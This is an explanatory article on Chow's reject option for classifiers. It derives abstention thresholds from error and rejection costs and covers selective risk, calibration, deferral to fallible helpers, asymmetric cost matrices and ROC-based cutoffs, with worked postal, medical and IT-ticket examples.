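# Chow's reject option: when a classifier should abstain, and what the rule gives a sequential agent

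## Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier is a procedure that takes an input, such as the image of a printed digit, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier with a reject option can also abstain, or "reject" the case, meaning that it returns no answer and hands the case to some fallback. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed in papers of 1957 and 1970 that abstaining is the better choice when the probability of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on the loss from abstaining relative to the loss from an error. Chow's rule covers a single decision about a single input. It does not carry over unchanged to an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, because an agent that stops halfway leaves the task half-finished.

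A mail-sorting machine may be unable to tell whether a smudged digit in a postal code is a 7 or a 1. It can guess, and risk sending the letter to the wrong town, or it can pass the image to a person. In the late 1990s, the United States Postal Service had 55 remote encoding centers, where staff deciphered addresses that the machines could not read (USPS, 2024). Machines in that decade read fewer than half of the addresses they processed. By 2024 they could read about 99 percent, and only the center in Salt Lake City was still open.

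### Probabilities and costs

Once the machine has measured the smudge, each digit has some probability of being the one on the envelope. This is its posterior probability, the probability of the class given the observed input. It depends on how common the digit is and how often that digit, when printed, produces this measurement. Suppose that only 1 and 7 are possible and that they are equally common. If three in a thousand printed 7s produce this measurement, and one in a thousand printed 1s do, then the posterior probability of 7 is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and that of 1 is 0.25. The best answer is 7, and the largest posterior probability, 0.75, is the chance that this answer is right.

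A cost measures how bad an outcome is, usually with 0 for a right answer and 1 for an error. The rejection cost, d, is the cost of abstaining once on that scale. The expected cost of an action is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. If the digit has a 0.75 probability of being a 7, answering "7" has an expected cost of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. This is the image's conditional risk, the expected cost of the best answer to that particular input. When all errors cost the same, it is the probability that the answer is wrong. Abstaining costs d whatever the digit is, so the machine should abstain if d is 0.1 and answer "7" if d is 0.4.

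Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity as arising where the correct label is unclear, as with the smudge between 1 and 7, and novelty as arising where the training data held little or nothing like the input. Chow's theory deals with ambiguity. It assumes a known list of classes whose probabilities sum to one, so a Greek letter on the envelope would still receive a posterior probability for each digit, and one of these could be high.

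### Chow's two papers

In the 1950s, offices wanted machines that could read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory, which ranks decision rules by their expected loss. The paper, reprinted with its 1970 successor in Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, also describes the hardware. A magnet magnetizes the character, a read head turns it into an electrical signal, and a delay line holds samples of that signal as a list of voltages. Because of worn print and noisy devices, the voltages rarely match those of a perfect character. A simple machine would compare them with the voltages for each ideal character, name the closest match, and reject the input if the second-closest match was nearly as close.

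Chow asked what the best possible machine would do. The designer first assigns a cost to every pairing of a true character with a decision. A misreading costs more than a rejection, and a rejection costs more than a correct reading. The machine has one channel for each character it might name and a separate channel for rejection. For the observed voltages v, the channel for decision j computes

X_j(v) = Σ_i w_ij · p_i · F(v | i),

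where p_i is how common character i is, F(v | i) is the probability density of these voltages when i is the true character, and w_ij is the cost of decision j in that case. A comparison circuit then picks the channel with the smallest output. The smudged digit shows how this works. With p = 0.5 for both digits, densities of 0.003 for 7 and 0.001 for 1, an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of 0.1, the channel for "7" gives 0.0005, the channel for "1" gives 0.0015 and the rejection channel gives 0.0002. The machine rejects. Dividing each output by 0.002, the total density of the voltages, turns them into the expected costs 0.25, 0.75 and 0.1, as before. Rejection is one more decision with an expected cost of its own, and the machine needs no additional test for doubt.

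The same paper contains a version without costs, in which the designer fixes the share of characters that the machine may reject and minimizes errors at that share. Chow acknowledged that the main difficulty is obtaining the noise statistics, which the design requires in advance and which are usually hard to estimate realistically. The optimum machine therefore serves mostly as an ideal on which to pattern real circuits. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification.

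Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the general relation between errors and rejections, which makes it possible to compute an optimum system's error rate from its rejections alone. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, credited Chow with the optimal rejection threshold. They justified the reject option on the grounds that a system that must decide on every observation may make many errors. They also noted that communication engineers, who face the same choice when a received symbol is unclear, call rejections "erasures". El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, later adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option.

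### What an abstention leads to

Chow called the costs "a datum of the problem", meaning that the designer supplies them and the theory takes them as given. In practice, the rejection cost depends on the fallback. The 1970 paper, in Agrawala's reprint, mentions "rescan or manual inspection". A rescan takes little effort, but it helps only if the problem arose during scanning, for example from a speck of dust on the read head that may be gone the second time. It won't remove a smudge on the paper. A medical classifier may call for a second test, which costs money, takes time, and may carry a risk for the patient.

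Human readers cost more, and they also make mistakes. Suppose a clerk's time costs 5 cents an image and a misrouted letter costs a dollar. If the clerk never erred, d would be 0.05. If the clerk misreads one in ten of the images the machine passes on, those mistakes add an expected 0.10, and d is 0.15, still below the smudged digit's 0.25. A clerk who misreads three in ten brings d to 0.35, and the machine does better to guess. The relevant error rate is the clerk's rate on the hard images, which may be much higher than on ordinary mail. Passing images to people is worthwhile when they are good at reading the ones the machine classifies poorly. For medical diagnosis, *Classification with Reject Option* describes a classifier that handles the easy cases and defers the difficult ones, freeing staff time.

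The fallback can also be another machine. A small, cheap classifier can send its hard cases to a larger and slower one, and d is then the cost of running the larger system plus the expected loss from its errors. There may also be no fallback, as in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, where the classifier that abstains outputs "I don't know" and nothing further happens. Whoever wanted the answer bears the loss, and may look elsewhere, guess or go without. That loss is harder to quantify than the cost of a fallback, and it may differ a good deal between users.

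### Counting errors and abstentions

Suppose a classifier receives 100 cases. It answers 80 of them, 76 correctly and 4 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 20. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is 80%. Its error rate E, the share of all cases (including abstentions) that it answers incorrectly, is 4/100, or 4%. Its selective risk, the share of answered cases that it gets wrong, is 4/80, or 5%. Selective risk always equals E divided by coverage, here 0.04/0.80 = 0.05.

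A sorting office operator needs E to know how many letters per hundred will go astray through machine error, while someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the selective risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who wants to know the risk of a misclassification. The abstentions are irrelevant to this patient because the system has already accepted the case.

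The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the classifier becomes stricter and withdraws 30 of its 80 answers, 29 of them right and 1 wrong, it is left with 50 answers and 3 errors. E falls from 4% to 3%, but selective risk rises from 5% to 6%. Withdrawing answers can never raise E, since it can only remove errors from the count. It raises selective risk whenever the withdrawn answers had a lower error rate than the classifier's answers overall. A system that abstains on everything has an E of zero and an undefined selective risk.

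Neither measure counts the correct answers lost by abstaining. If the original classifier would have answered 14 of the 20 declined cases correctly, abstaining prevented 6 errors but lost 14 correct answers. Chow remarked in 1970 that errors are seldom exchanged for rejections one for one, because some cases that would have been recognized correctly are also rejected. Whether the exchange was worth making depends on d. If the classifier had to answer every case, it would make 10 errors, for a total loss of 10. With abstention, the total loss is 4 + 20d, which is lower when d is below 0.3.

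Older and newer writers often use different denominators. Highleyman (1962), in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, described the popular practice of his day, which was to report misread and rejected patterns as proportions of all the test data. The misread proportion is E, which is also Chow's error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured a classifier by coverage and selective risk, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) still defines selective risk as the error among accepted inputs. Traub and colleagues returned to the older denominator with "generalized risk", which equals E when answers are scored only as right or wrong. A 4% error rate in one paper and a 5% risk in another may therefore describe the same system. The USPS figures are coverages, so they show how many addresses the machines could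 read but not how many they misread.

### Ordering and calibration

A classifier that can abstain usually attaches a confidence score to each answer and abstains when the score falls below a cutoff. A confidence score is any number used to rank cases by how likely the classifier is to answer them correctly. It may look like a probability without being one.

Suppose a classifier answers 100 cases, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and gives every correct answer a score of 0.95 and every incorrect answer a score of 0.90. These scores rank the answers perfectly, since a cutoff at 0.92 accepts all 60 correct answers and rejects all 40 incorrect ones. But they are badly calibrated. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.80 are correct, and here none of the answers scored 0.90 is correct. An operator who treated the scores as probabilities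 and accepted anything above 0.80 would accept all 100 answers, including the 40 errors. Conversely, a score of 0.60 on every answer would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the operator choose between them.

Recalibrating a score often leaves the order of the cases unchanged. If the new score is a strictly increasing function of the old one, the classifier answers exactly the same cases at any given coverage. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes this point about the accuracy of selected answers. Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate neural networks, divides the raw class scores by a single fitted constant before converting them to probabilities. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) counts it among the order-preserving methods, which do not correct ranking errors, while *What Does It Take to Build a Performant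 Selective Classifier?* (2025) says it can modestly improve ranking. This small difference arises with three or more classes, where the top probability depends on all the raw scores and two inputs can occasionally change places. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order. A substantially better ordering requires more information, for instance from an ensemble of several models or from the network's internal features.

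Calibration can also hide differences between cases, because it is a property of averages. Among the answers with a score of 0.80, half may come from clean prints and be right 95% of the time, and half from smudged ones and be right 65% of the time. The score is calibrated, since the average is 80%, but a better score would rank the clean prints above the smudged ones. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) addresses this by estimating how risky each calibrated prediction still is and reordering the predictions accordingly.

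How much calibration matters depends on how the operator chooses the cutoff. If staff can check 20 images in every 100, the classifier sends them the 20 with the lowest scores, and only the order of the scores matters. If the operator instead sets the cutoff by comparing the expected losses of answering and abstaining, the scores need to be accurate probabilities. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of d = 0.2, and only 60% of the answers with a score of 0.90 are correct. The score implies an expected loss of 0.10 for answering, which is less than the loss for abstaining, but the true expected loss is 0.40, twice the loss for abstaining.

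## Chow's rule and its threshold

Chow's rule sets the cutoff for abstaining when the designer knows the true posterior probabilities for every input. The cutoff depends only on the losses assigned to errors and abstentions. In the simplest version, every error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of d.

### Deriving the rule

A policy assigns to each input x an action a(x), which is either one of the classes or abstention. Its total expected cost is

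Σ_x P(x) · c(a(x), x),

where P(x) is the probability of meeting input x and c(a, x) is the expected cost of taking action a on it. For continuous measurements, such as the voltages in Chow's machine, an integral replaces the sum. The action for one input appears in one term and in no other, so changing it changes the cost of that input alone. The designer can therefore minimize the whole sum by picking the cheapest action for each input separately. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, observes that the rule follows almost immediately from this step.

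It remains to find the cheapest action. Answering with class k is wrong whenever the true class is something else, so it costs 1 − P(k | x). The cheapest answer is the class with the largest posterior probability. If m(x) stands for that probability, the best answer costs 1 − m(x) and abstaining costs d. Answering is cheaper when 1 − m(x) < d, which rearranges to

m(x) > 1 − d.

This is Chow's rule, and 1 − d is the acceptance threshold. The smudged digit's best answer has a probability of 0.75. When d is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 and the classifier abstains. When d is 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 and it answers.

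If m(x) equals 1 − d, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) choose answering in this case in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, while Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) choose abstaining in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*.

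The threshold does not depend on how hard the classification problem is. Cleaner print or a better scanner changes how many inputs reach 0.9, but the threshold stays at 0.9 as long as an abstention is still considered a tenth as bad as an error.

### The threshold from three raw costs

Real costs rarely come as 0, d and 1. Let C_c be the cost of a correct answer, C_r the cost of a rejection and C_e the cost of an error, in any unit. If the best answer is right with probability p, answering costs p · C_c + (1 − p) · C_e in expectation, and abstaining costs C_r. The two are equal when

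p = (C_e − C_r) / (C_e − C_c),

which is the form of the threshold in *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, a set of lecture slides. Subtracting it from 1 gives the rejection cost on the 0-to-1 scale,

d = (C_r − C_c) / (C_e − C_c).

Mohannazadeh Bakhtiari and Villmann (2023), in *Classification by Components Including Chow's Reject Option*, credit this formula to Chow and stress that it requires C_c < C_r < C_e. If a rejection cost less than a correct answer, the machine should never answer, and if it cost more than an error, the machine should never abstain. The threshold depends only on the differences between the costs. For example, a scanning charge of 2 cents on every image raises all three costs equally and does not change the threshold.

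The letter t has two meanings in the literature. Mohannazadeh Bakhtiari and Villmann, following Chow, reject when m(x) is below 1 − t, so their optimal t is d. Hellman and Raviv reject when m(x) is below t, so their t is the acceptance threshold.

Suppose an error costs $50, a human review costs $5 and always finds the right answer, and a correct answer from the machine costs nothing. Then d = 5/50 = 0.10 and the threshold is 0.90. Three cases arrive, with probabilities of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.70 that the machine's best answer is right.

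| Probability of being right | Expected cost of answering | Cost of review | Action under the rule | Expected cost under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | $1.50 | $5 | answer | $1.50 |
| 0.92 | $4.00 | $5 | answer | $4.00 |
| 0.70 | $15.00 | $5 | review | $5.00 |
| Total | $20.50 | $15 | | $10.50 |

Answering everything costs almost twice as much as following the rule, and the whole difference comes from the third case. Reviewing everything wastes $3.50 on the first case and only $1 on the second, which lies close to the threshold. About eight of every hundred answers to cases like the second will be wrong, at $50 each, but answering all hundred still costs less than reviewing them. If the probabilities are true, the threshold keeps the selective risk from exceeding d, because each answer has at most that chance of being wrong.

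IT support has a similar cost structure. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, studied software that either routes employees' support requests to one of eight queues or leaves them to a human triager. Gupta set the cost of a correct route at 0, of human triage at 1 and of a wrong route at 5, because a misrouted ticket still needs triage, after a delay and some duplicated work. The threshold is then (5 − 1)/5 = 0.80. These costs are illustrative, and Gupta tells organizations to estimate their own. Gupta also varied the cost of triage from 0.5 to 2 and the cost of a wrong route from 2 to 20. The threshold rises to 0.975 when triage costs 0.5 and a wrong route costs 20. It falls to zero when both cost 2, and the software should then route every ticket.

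The formula can also run backwards, from a threshold to the costs that produce it. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, analyzes a scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed for testing language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Written as costs, these are −1, 0 and t/(1 − t), so

d = 1 / (1 + t/(1 − t)) = 1 − t,

and the acceptance threshold is t. An examiner who wants answers only from models that are at least 75% likely to be right should therefore deduct 3 points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points.

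### When abstaining never pays

With two classes, the larger posterior probability is at least 1/2, so the best answer has an expected loss of at most 1/2, and abstaining cannot improve on it if d is 1/2 or more. With K classes, the largest posterior is at least 1/K, so the limit becomes 1 − 1/K, as Ramaswamy and colleagues point out. For the ten digits the limit is 0.9, because a guess is right one time in ten even when the image carries no information and the digits are equally common.

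In one of Gupta's settings, triage costs 1.5 and a wrong route costs 2, so d is 0.75. With eight queues the limit on d is 0.875, so triage is still worthwhile for a ticket that could belong almost anywhere. If the company had only two queues, it should never use the triager at those costs.

For d up to 1/2, the classifier answers only when one class has at least half of the probability. For larger d, it may answer even when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If d is 0.7 and the three most probable digits have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the classifier should name the first, because its expected loss is 0.6, compared with 0.7 for abstaining. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that problems with d above 1/2 are fundamentally harder to learn. Below 1/2, a learner only has to find out whether some class has a probability above 1 − d, since at most one class can. Above 1/2, several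 classes may exceed 1 − d, and the learner must also find out which of them is most probable.

Jiang extends the two-class limit to a learner that has only labeled examples and does not know the posteriors. Jiang assumes noiseless labels and considers the lowest expected loss that a learner can guarantee. When t is at most 1/2 (d is at least 1/2), the option to abstain does not reduce this loss.

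With two classes, let P be the posterior probability of class 1. The machine abstains when P lies in the band between d and 1 − d, names class 1 above the band, and names class 2 below it. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) reaches the same result by noting that abstaining has the lowest expected loss when d is smaller than both posteriors. At d = 0.1 the band runs from 0.1 to 0.9. It narrows as d grows and closes when d reaches 1/2. If the classes are equally common and d = 0.1, the machine should answer only if the measurement is more than nine times as likely under one class as under the other, so it should abstain on the smudge, which was three times as likely under 7 as under 1.

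The threshold also caps how often the machine can abstain. Every case it rejects has a chance of error above d, so if it rejects a share R of all cases, answering them instead would add at least d × R to its error rate. Hellman and Raviv derived this inequality for two classes, and the argument holds for any number of classes. A machine that errs on 2% of cases when it answers them all can therefore reject at most 20% at d = 0.1.

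The cap can help show that a network's outputs are not true posteriors. Mohannazadeh Bakhtiari and Villmann trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the reject option built into its training. The network rejected about 0.1% of the digits at d = 0.9, the cap for ten classes, and 36% at d = 0.89. If its outputs had been true posteriors, any classifier that answered every digit would have been wrong on at least 0.89 × 0.36, or 32%, of them. Yet an earlier network of the same type, with no reject option, had an error rate of 10.5%. The later network's outputs must have been far too low as estimates of the chance that its best answer was right.

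### Other losses and costs that vary

The equal cost of errors entered the derivation only when it came to pricing the best answer. For a general loss ℓ(y, ŷ), the cost of answering ŷ when the truth is y, the best answer to input x has the conditional risk

r(x) = min_ŷ Σ_y P(y | x) · ℓ(y, ŷ).

The classifier should abstain when r(x) exceeds the rejection cost, now measured in the same units as the loss. When some errors carry a larger loss than others, the answer with the lowest expected loss may not be the most probable class. Franc and colleagues note that Chow's 1970 paper treated only errors of equal loss, and they refer readers to work from the 2000s for the general version. The 1957 machine, with its full table of costs, already implemented the general version for a finite list of characters.

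The general rule also covers predictions of quantities. Suppose a machine estimates the weight of a parcel from a photograph, with squared error as the loss. If the parcel is equally likely to weigh 2 kg or 4 kg, the best estimate is 3 kg, and the conditional risk is the variance of the weight, 1 kg². Cheng and colleagues show that under squared error the machine should abstain whenever the variance of the true value, given the input, exceeds the rejection cost. The rejection cost must therefore be in squared kilograms, although weighing the parcel on a scale takes staff time, which is measured in minutes. Franc and colleagues see this mismatch of units as a real obstacle to stating a rejection cost in some applications.

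The designer may also be unable to change the classifier, for example because a supplier provides it. Soen's version of the rule takes the classifier as given and abstains when the expected loss of the classifier's answer is at least the rejection cost. With equal error costs, the rule compares 1 − d with the true probability of the class the classifier predicts, which may not be the most probable class. If the classifier labels a digit as 1 when the true posterior probability of 7 is 0.95, the probability to compare is that of 1, which is at most 0.05.

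The rejection cost can also vary by input. Cheng and colleagues write it as c(x), so the classifier answers when m(x) > 1 − c(x). The proof is unchanged, since it compares the two actions at each input separately. A clerk may read a clearly printed foreign address in seconds but need several minutes for a water-damaged one. If c(x) is 0.05 for the first and 0.40 for the second, the machine should send the printed address to the clerk at a probability of 0.90 and answer the damaged one at 0.65. A single cutoff on the probability of being right can't produce both decisions, because any cutoff low enough to accept the damaged address also accepts the printed one.

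### Help from someone who makes mistakes

The $5 review always found the right answer. Now suppose that the helper is right with probability q and charges a fee g, and that an error costs L whoever makes it. If the machine is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p)L. Passing the case on costs g + (1 − q)L. The machine should answer when

p > q − g/L,

so the rejection cost is d = (1 − q) + g/L, the same sum as for the clerk who misread one image in ten.

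With a $5 fee and a $50 error, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 if the reviewer is right 95% of the time. The machine should still pass on the case it has a 0.70 probability of getting right, because passing has an expected cost of $7.50 and answering $15. If the reviewer is right only 75% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.65 and the machine should answer. The reviewer's extra five percentage points of accuracy would save only $2.50 in expected errors, less than the $5 fee.

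Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the same rule for any loss. The machine should hand a case over when its expected loss exceeds the helper's by at least the fee. If the fee is zero, the threshold is q. Leaving out the helper's loss gives Chow's original setting, which has a fixed penalty for abstaining and doesn't model what happens next. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) describes the comparison between machine and expert as a generalized form of Chow's rule, in which the fixed penalty corresponds to an expert of known accuracy.

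A helper's accuracy usually differs from case to case, so the machine's confidence alone is a poor guide. For example, the machine might read a blurred image correctly with probability 0.60 and the helper with probability 0.62, while for an odd but legible image the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.99. With g/L = 0.10, the thresholds are 0.52 and 0.89. The machine should therefore keep the blurred image and pass on the legible one, although it is more confident about the legible one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the corresponding condition for a cascade, in which a second model takes over cases from a first. Handing over is optimal when the expected reduction in error exceeds the penalty for calling the second model.

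A classifier may have several helpers to choose from. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests giving each helper its own cost, made up of a fixed charge and a penalty if that helper is wrong. The classifier then compares the expected cost of its own answer with that of the cheapest helper. Suppose a clerk charges $5 and is right 95% of the time, while a specialist charges $12 and is right 99% of the time. If an error costs $50, the clerk's expected cost is $7.50 and the specialist's is $12.50, so the classifier should defer to the clerk unless its own answer is at least 85% likely to be right. If an error costs $500, the clerk's expected cost rises to $30 and the specialist's to only $17, so the specialist becomes the better fallback and the threshold rises to 96.6%.

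### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the true posterior probabilities are known. Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, considered Chow's rule "rarely applicable" in its original form because this assumption is so hard to satisfy. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the designer replaces the true posteriors with inaccurate estimates.

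The designer must also know the costs, and they must stay constant or change in a known way. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) covers a helper whose reliability changes over time. With no fee, the best policy hands a case over when the helper's current chance of being right is at least as high as the machine's. A fee can be added to this comparison as before. Suppose the clerk with the $5 fee is right 95% of the time in the morning but only 80% by the end of a shift, and an error costs $50. The threshold should then fall from 0.85 to 0.70 over the shift. A machine that keeps the morning threshold will hand over an end-of-shift image that it would read correctly with probability 0.80. The expected cost of handing it over is $15, compared with $10 for answering.

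Chow's rule also assumes that the machine makes one decision per case, so abstaining hands the case off at a fixed cost. A rescan breaks this assumption because the machine has to decide again afterward. Suppose that a rescan costs $2 and has an even chance of making the digit perfectly clear, and that otherwise the image looks the same as before. For the case with probability 0.70, the expected cost of a rescan is $2 plus half the cost of whatever the machine does if the rescan fails. If it then sends the image for the $5 review, the total is $4.50, which is less than going to review directly. If it guesses instead, the total is $9.50. The cost of the first abstention now depends on the machine's later choice, so the designer has to work out that choice first.

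Finally, the proof assumes that a decision on one case doesn't affect later cases. This assumption let the designer minimize the sum term by term. But each image the machine passes on adds to the clerk's pile, and a clerk with a large pile may read the next image later or less carefully. Abstaining on one letter then increases the loss from abstaining on another, so choosing the action with the lowest loss for each letter separately may not minimize the total loss for the day's mail.

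## Thresholds when errors have different costs

A missed case of heart disease can kill the patient, while a false alarm leads to further tests and a few days of worry. A classifier should therefore require stronger evidence to call a patient healthy than to call a patient diseased. A single threshold on the probability of being right would require the same certainty for both answers, so the classifier needs a separate threshold for each.

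The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Heart)*, a data set of 270 patients with 13 measurements each, comes with a cost matrix that assigns 5 to a missed case of heart disease, 1 to a false alarm and 0 to a correct answer.

### Two thresholds

Let P be the probability that a patient has the disease. Suppose that the classifier can also refer the patient to a specialist, who always finds the right answer, at a cost of d = 0.3. The unit is now the cost of the cheaper error. The three actions have these expected costs:

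- answering "healthy" costs 5P,
- answering "diseased" costs 1 − P,
- referring the patient costs 0.3.

Answering "healthy" has a lower expected cost than referring when P is below 0.06, and answering "diseased" does when P is above 0.70. The classifier should refer between these values. If both errors cost 1, it would refer between 0.30 and 0.70. Raising the cost of a miss to 5 moves only the lower threshold, because the upper one depends on the cost of a false alarm.

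The same comparison gives a general rule for classes numbered 0 and 1. Let P be the probability of class 1. Suppose a false positive (answering 1 when the truth is 0) costs θ and a false negative (answering 0 when the truth is 1) costs 1. The expected cost is P for answering 0, θ(1 − P) for answering 1, and d for abstaining. The classifier should answer 0 when P < d, answer 1 when P > 1 − d/θ, and abstain in between. With θ = 5 and d = 0.3, it abstains when P is between 0.30 and 0.94. These numbers might suit a spam filter with spam as class 1, since deleting a genuine message is worse than letting an advertisement through.

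In the clinic, a false negative costs more than a false positive, so the band is the mirror image of the spam filter's. Using the spam filter's band in the clinic would apply the factor of 5 to the wrong error. A patient with a 20% chance of disease would then go home at an expected cost of 1.00, although a referral costs 0.30.

| Rejection cost d | Clinic refers when P(disease) is between | Spam filter abstains when P(spam) is between |
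|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 and 0.90 | 0.10 and 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 and 0.30 | 0.70 and 0.86 |
| above 0.83 | never | never |

At d = 0.7, the clinic's classifier should refer a patient with a 20% chance of disease but diagnose disease in a patient with a 50% chance. Its most probable answer has an 80% chance of being right for the first patient and only 50% for the second. It should still refer the first patient, because the likely answer is "healthy" and wrongly calling a patient healthy has a high cost. When errors differ in cost, ranking cases by the probability of the best guess can therefore put them in the wrong order for abstention.

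### When the band closes

Abstaining can be worthwhile only when d is below θ/(1 + θ), the value at which the two edges of the band meet. This limit is 1/2 when the two errors cost the same and 5/6 when θ = 5. It approaches 1 as θ grows, so abstaining can be worthwhile even when it costs almost as much as the cheaper error. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, gives the limit in raw costs, as the product of the two error costs divided by their sum. If a miss costs $5,000 and a false alarm $1,000, referring a patient can be worthwhile only if the referral costs less than about $833.

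When a referral costs more than the limit, the classifier never abstains, and the problem becomes ordinary cost-sensitive classification. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle of predicting the class with the lowest expected cost. In the clinic, "diseased" has the lower expected cost when 1 − P < 5P, so the single threshold is P = 1/6, where both answers have an expected cost of 5/6. The better answer never has a higher expected cost than this, so a referral that costs more than 5/6 never lowers the expected cost.

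*Heart disease dataset* (John, 1994) lists how various algorithms performed under these costs on patients held out from training. A Bayes classifier did best, at a cost of 0.374 per patient. Calling everyone diseased cost 0.560, and a neural network did slightly worse, at 0.574. None of these algorithms could abstain. At d = 0.3, referring every patient would cost 0.300, less than the Bayes classifier.

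### A cost matrix with a reject column

A referral may also have a higher cost for some patients than for others. It takes up a healthy patient's afternoon but may delay treatment for a diseased patient. Pietraszek handles this by adding a column for rejection to the cost matrix (the table of costs).

| | Answer "healthy" | Answer "diseased" | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is healthy | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
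| Patient is diseased | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |

A referral now has an expected cost of 0.2(1 − P) + 1.0P, so the classifier should refer only when P is between about 0.05 and 0.44. At the flat cost of 0.3, it would refer a patient with a 60% chance of disease. It should now diagnose that patient immediately, because the risk from delay is greater than the risk of a false positive.

Abstaining is worthwhile for some values of P exactly when two ratios sum to less than 1. Each ratio is a referral cost divided by the cost of the error on the same kind of patient. This is Pietraszek's condition in another form. Here the sum is 0.2/1 + 1.0/5 = 0.4, so abstaining is sometimes worthwhile.

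The matrix can also include benefits from right answers. Pietraszek (2007), in *On the use of ROC analysis for the optimization of abstaining classifiers*, proves that adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the best decisions. The row depends on the patient's true condition, which the classifier can't affect, so the constant changes the cost of every action equally. A designer can therefore shift each row until the right answer costs 0. If right answers bring different benefits for the two classes, a referral cost that was the same for both classes will differ between them after the shift.

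Many cost matrices lead to the same decisions. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, shows that the six costs affect a two-class classifier only through its two thresholds. For example, a false alarm at 1, a miss at 11.67 and a flat referral cost of 0.556 give the same band as the table above. So someone who knew only which patients the clinic referred could not tell whether it was worried about delays or placed a very high cost on misses.

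### Thresholds from a ROC curve

Because true probabilities are hard to obtain, Tortorella proposed choosing the two cutoffs from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. As the cutoff on a classifier's score varies, the curve plots the true positive rate (the share of diseased patients who score above the cutoff) on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients who do) on the horizontal axis. A cutoff so high that nobody scores above it gives the point (0, 0). Lowering the cutoff moves the point up and to the right until everyone scores above it, at (1, 1).

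The slope of the curve is the rate at which lowering a cutoff adds diseased patients relative to healthy ones. Suppose the clinic sees equal numbers of both and a referral costs 0.3 for either. Changing a result from "refer" to "diseased" lowers the cost by 0.3 if the patient is diseased and raises it by 0.7 if the patient is healthy, so the clinic should lower the upper cutoff until the slope falls to 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Changing a result from "healthy" to "refer" lowers the cost by 4.7 for a diseased patient and raises it by 0.3 for a healthy one, so the clinic should lower the lower cutoff until the slope falls to 0.3/4.7, or 0.064.

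Tortorella finds these points by sliding lines with the two slopes until they touch the curve's convex hull, which bridges any dents in the curve with straight segments. If the slope for the upper cutoff is not the larger of the two, rejection does not lower the expected cost. If healthy patients outnumber diseased ones, both slopes must be multiplied by the ratio of healthy to diseased patients. Where one patient in twenty has the disease, the slopes become 44 and 1.2, so a patient needs a much higher score to be referred or called diseased.

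Santos-Pereira and Pires (2005), in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*, connected this method to a generalized version of Chow's rule through the slope of the ROC curve. At a given score, the slope equals the frequency of that score among diseased patients divided by its frequency among healthy ones. Multiplying the slope by the ratio of diseased to healthy patients gives the odds of disease. If the two groups are the same size, a slope of 2.33 means a probability of 0.70, and a slope of 0.064 means 0.06, the same thresholds as before. The two rules agree if the score ranks patients in the order of their true probabilities.

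When scores are imperfect, Chow's rule and the ROC method can set different thresholds. Tortorella trained a small neural network to detect diabetes, using data on 768 women, and tried seven sets of costs and benefits. Rejection was worthwhile under three of them. Under the mildest of those three, Chow's rule would reject cases with true probabilities between 0.30 and 0.375, while the ROC method rejected cases with scores between 0.20 and 0.25.

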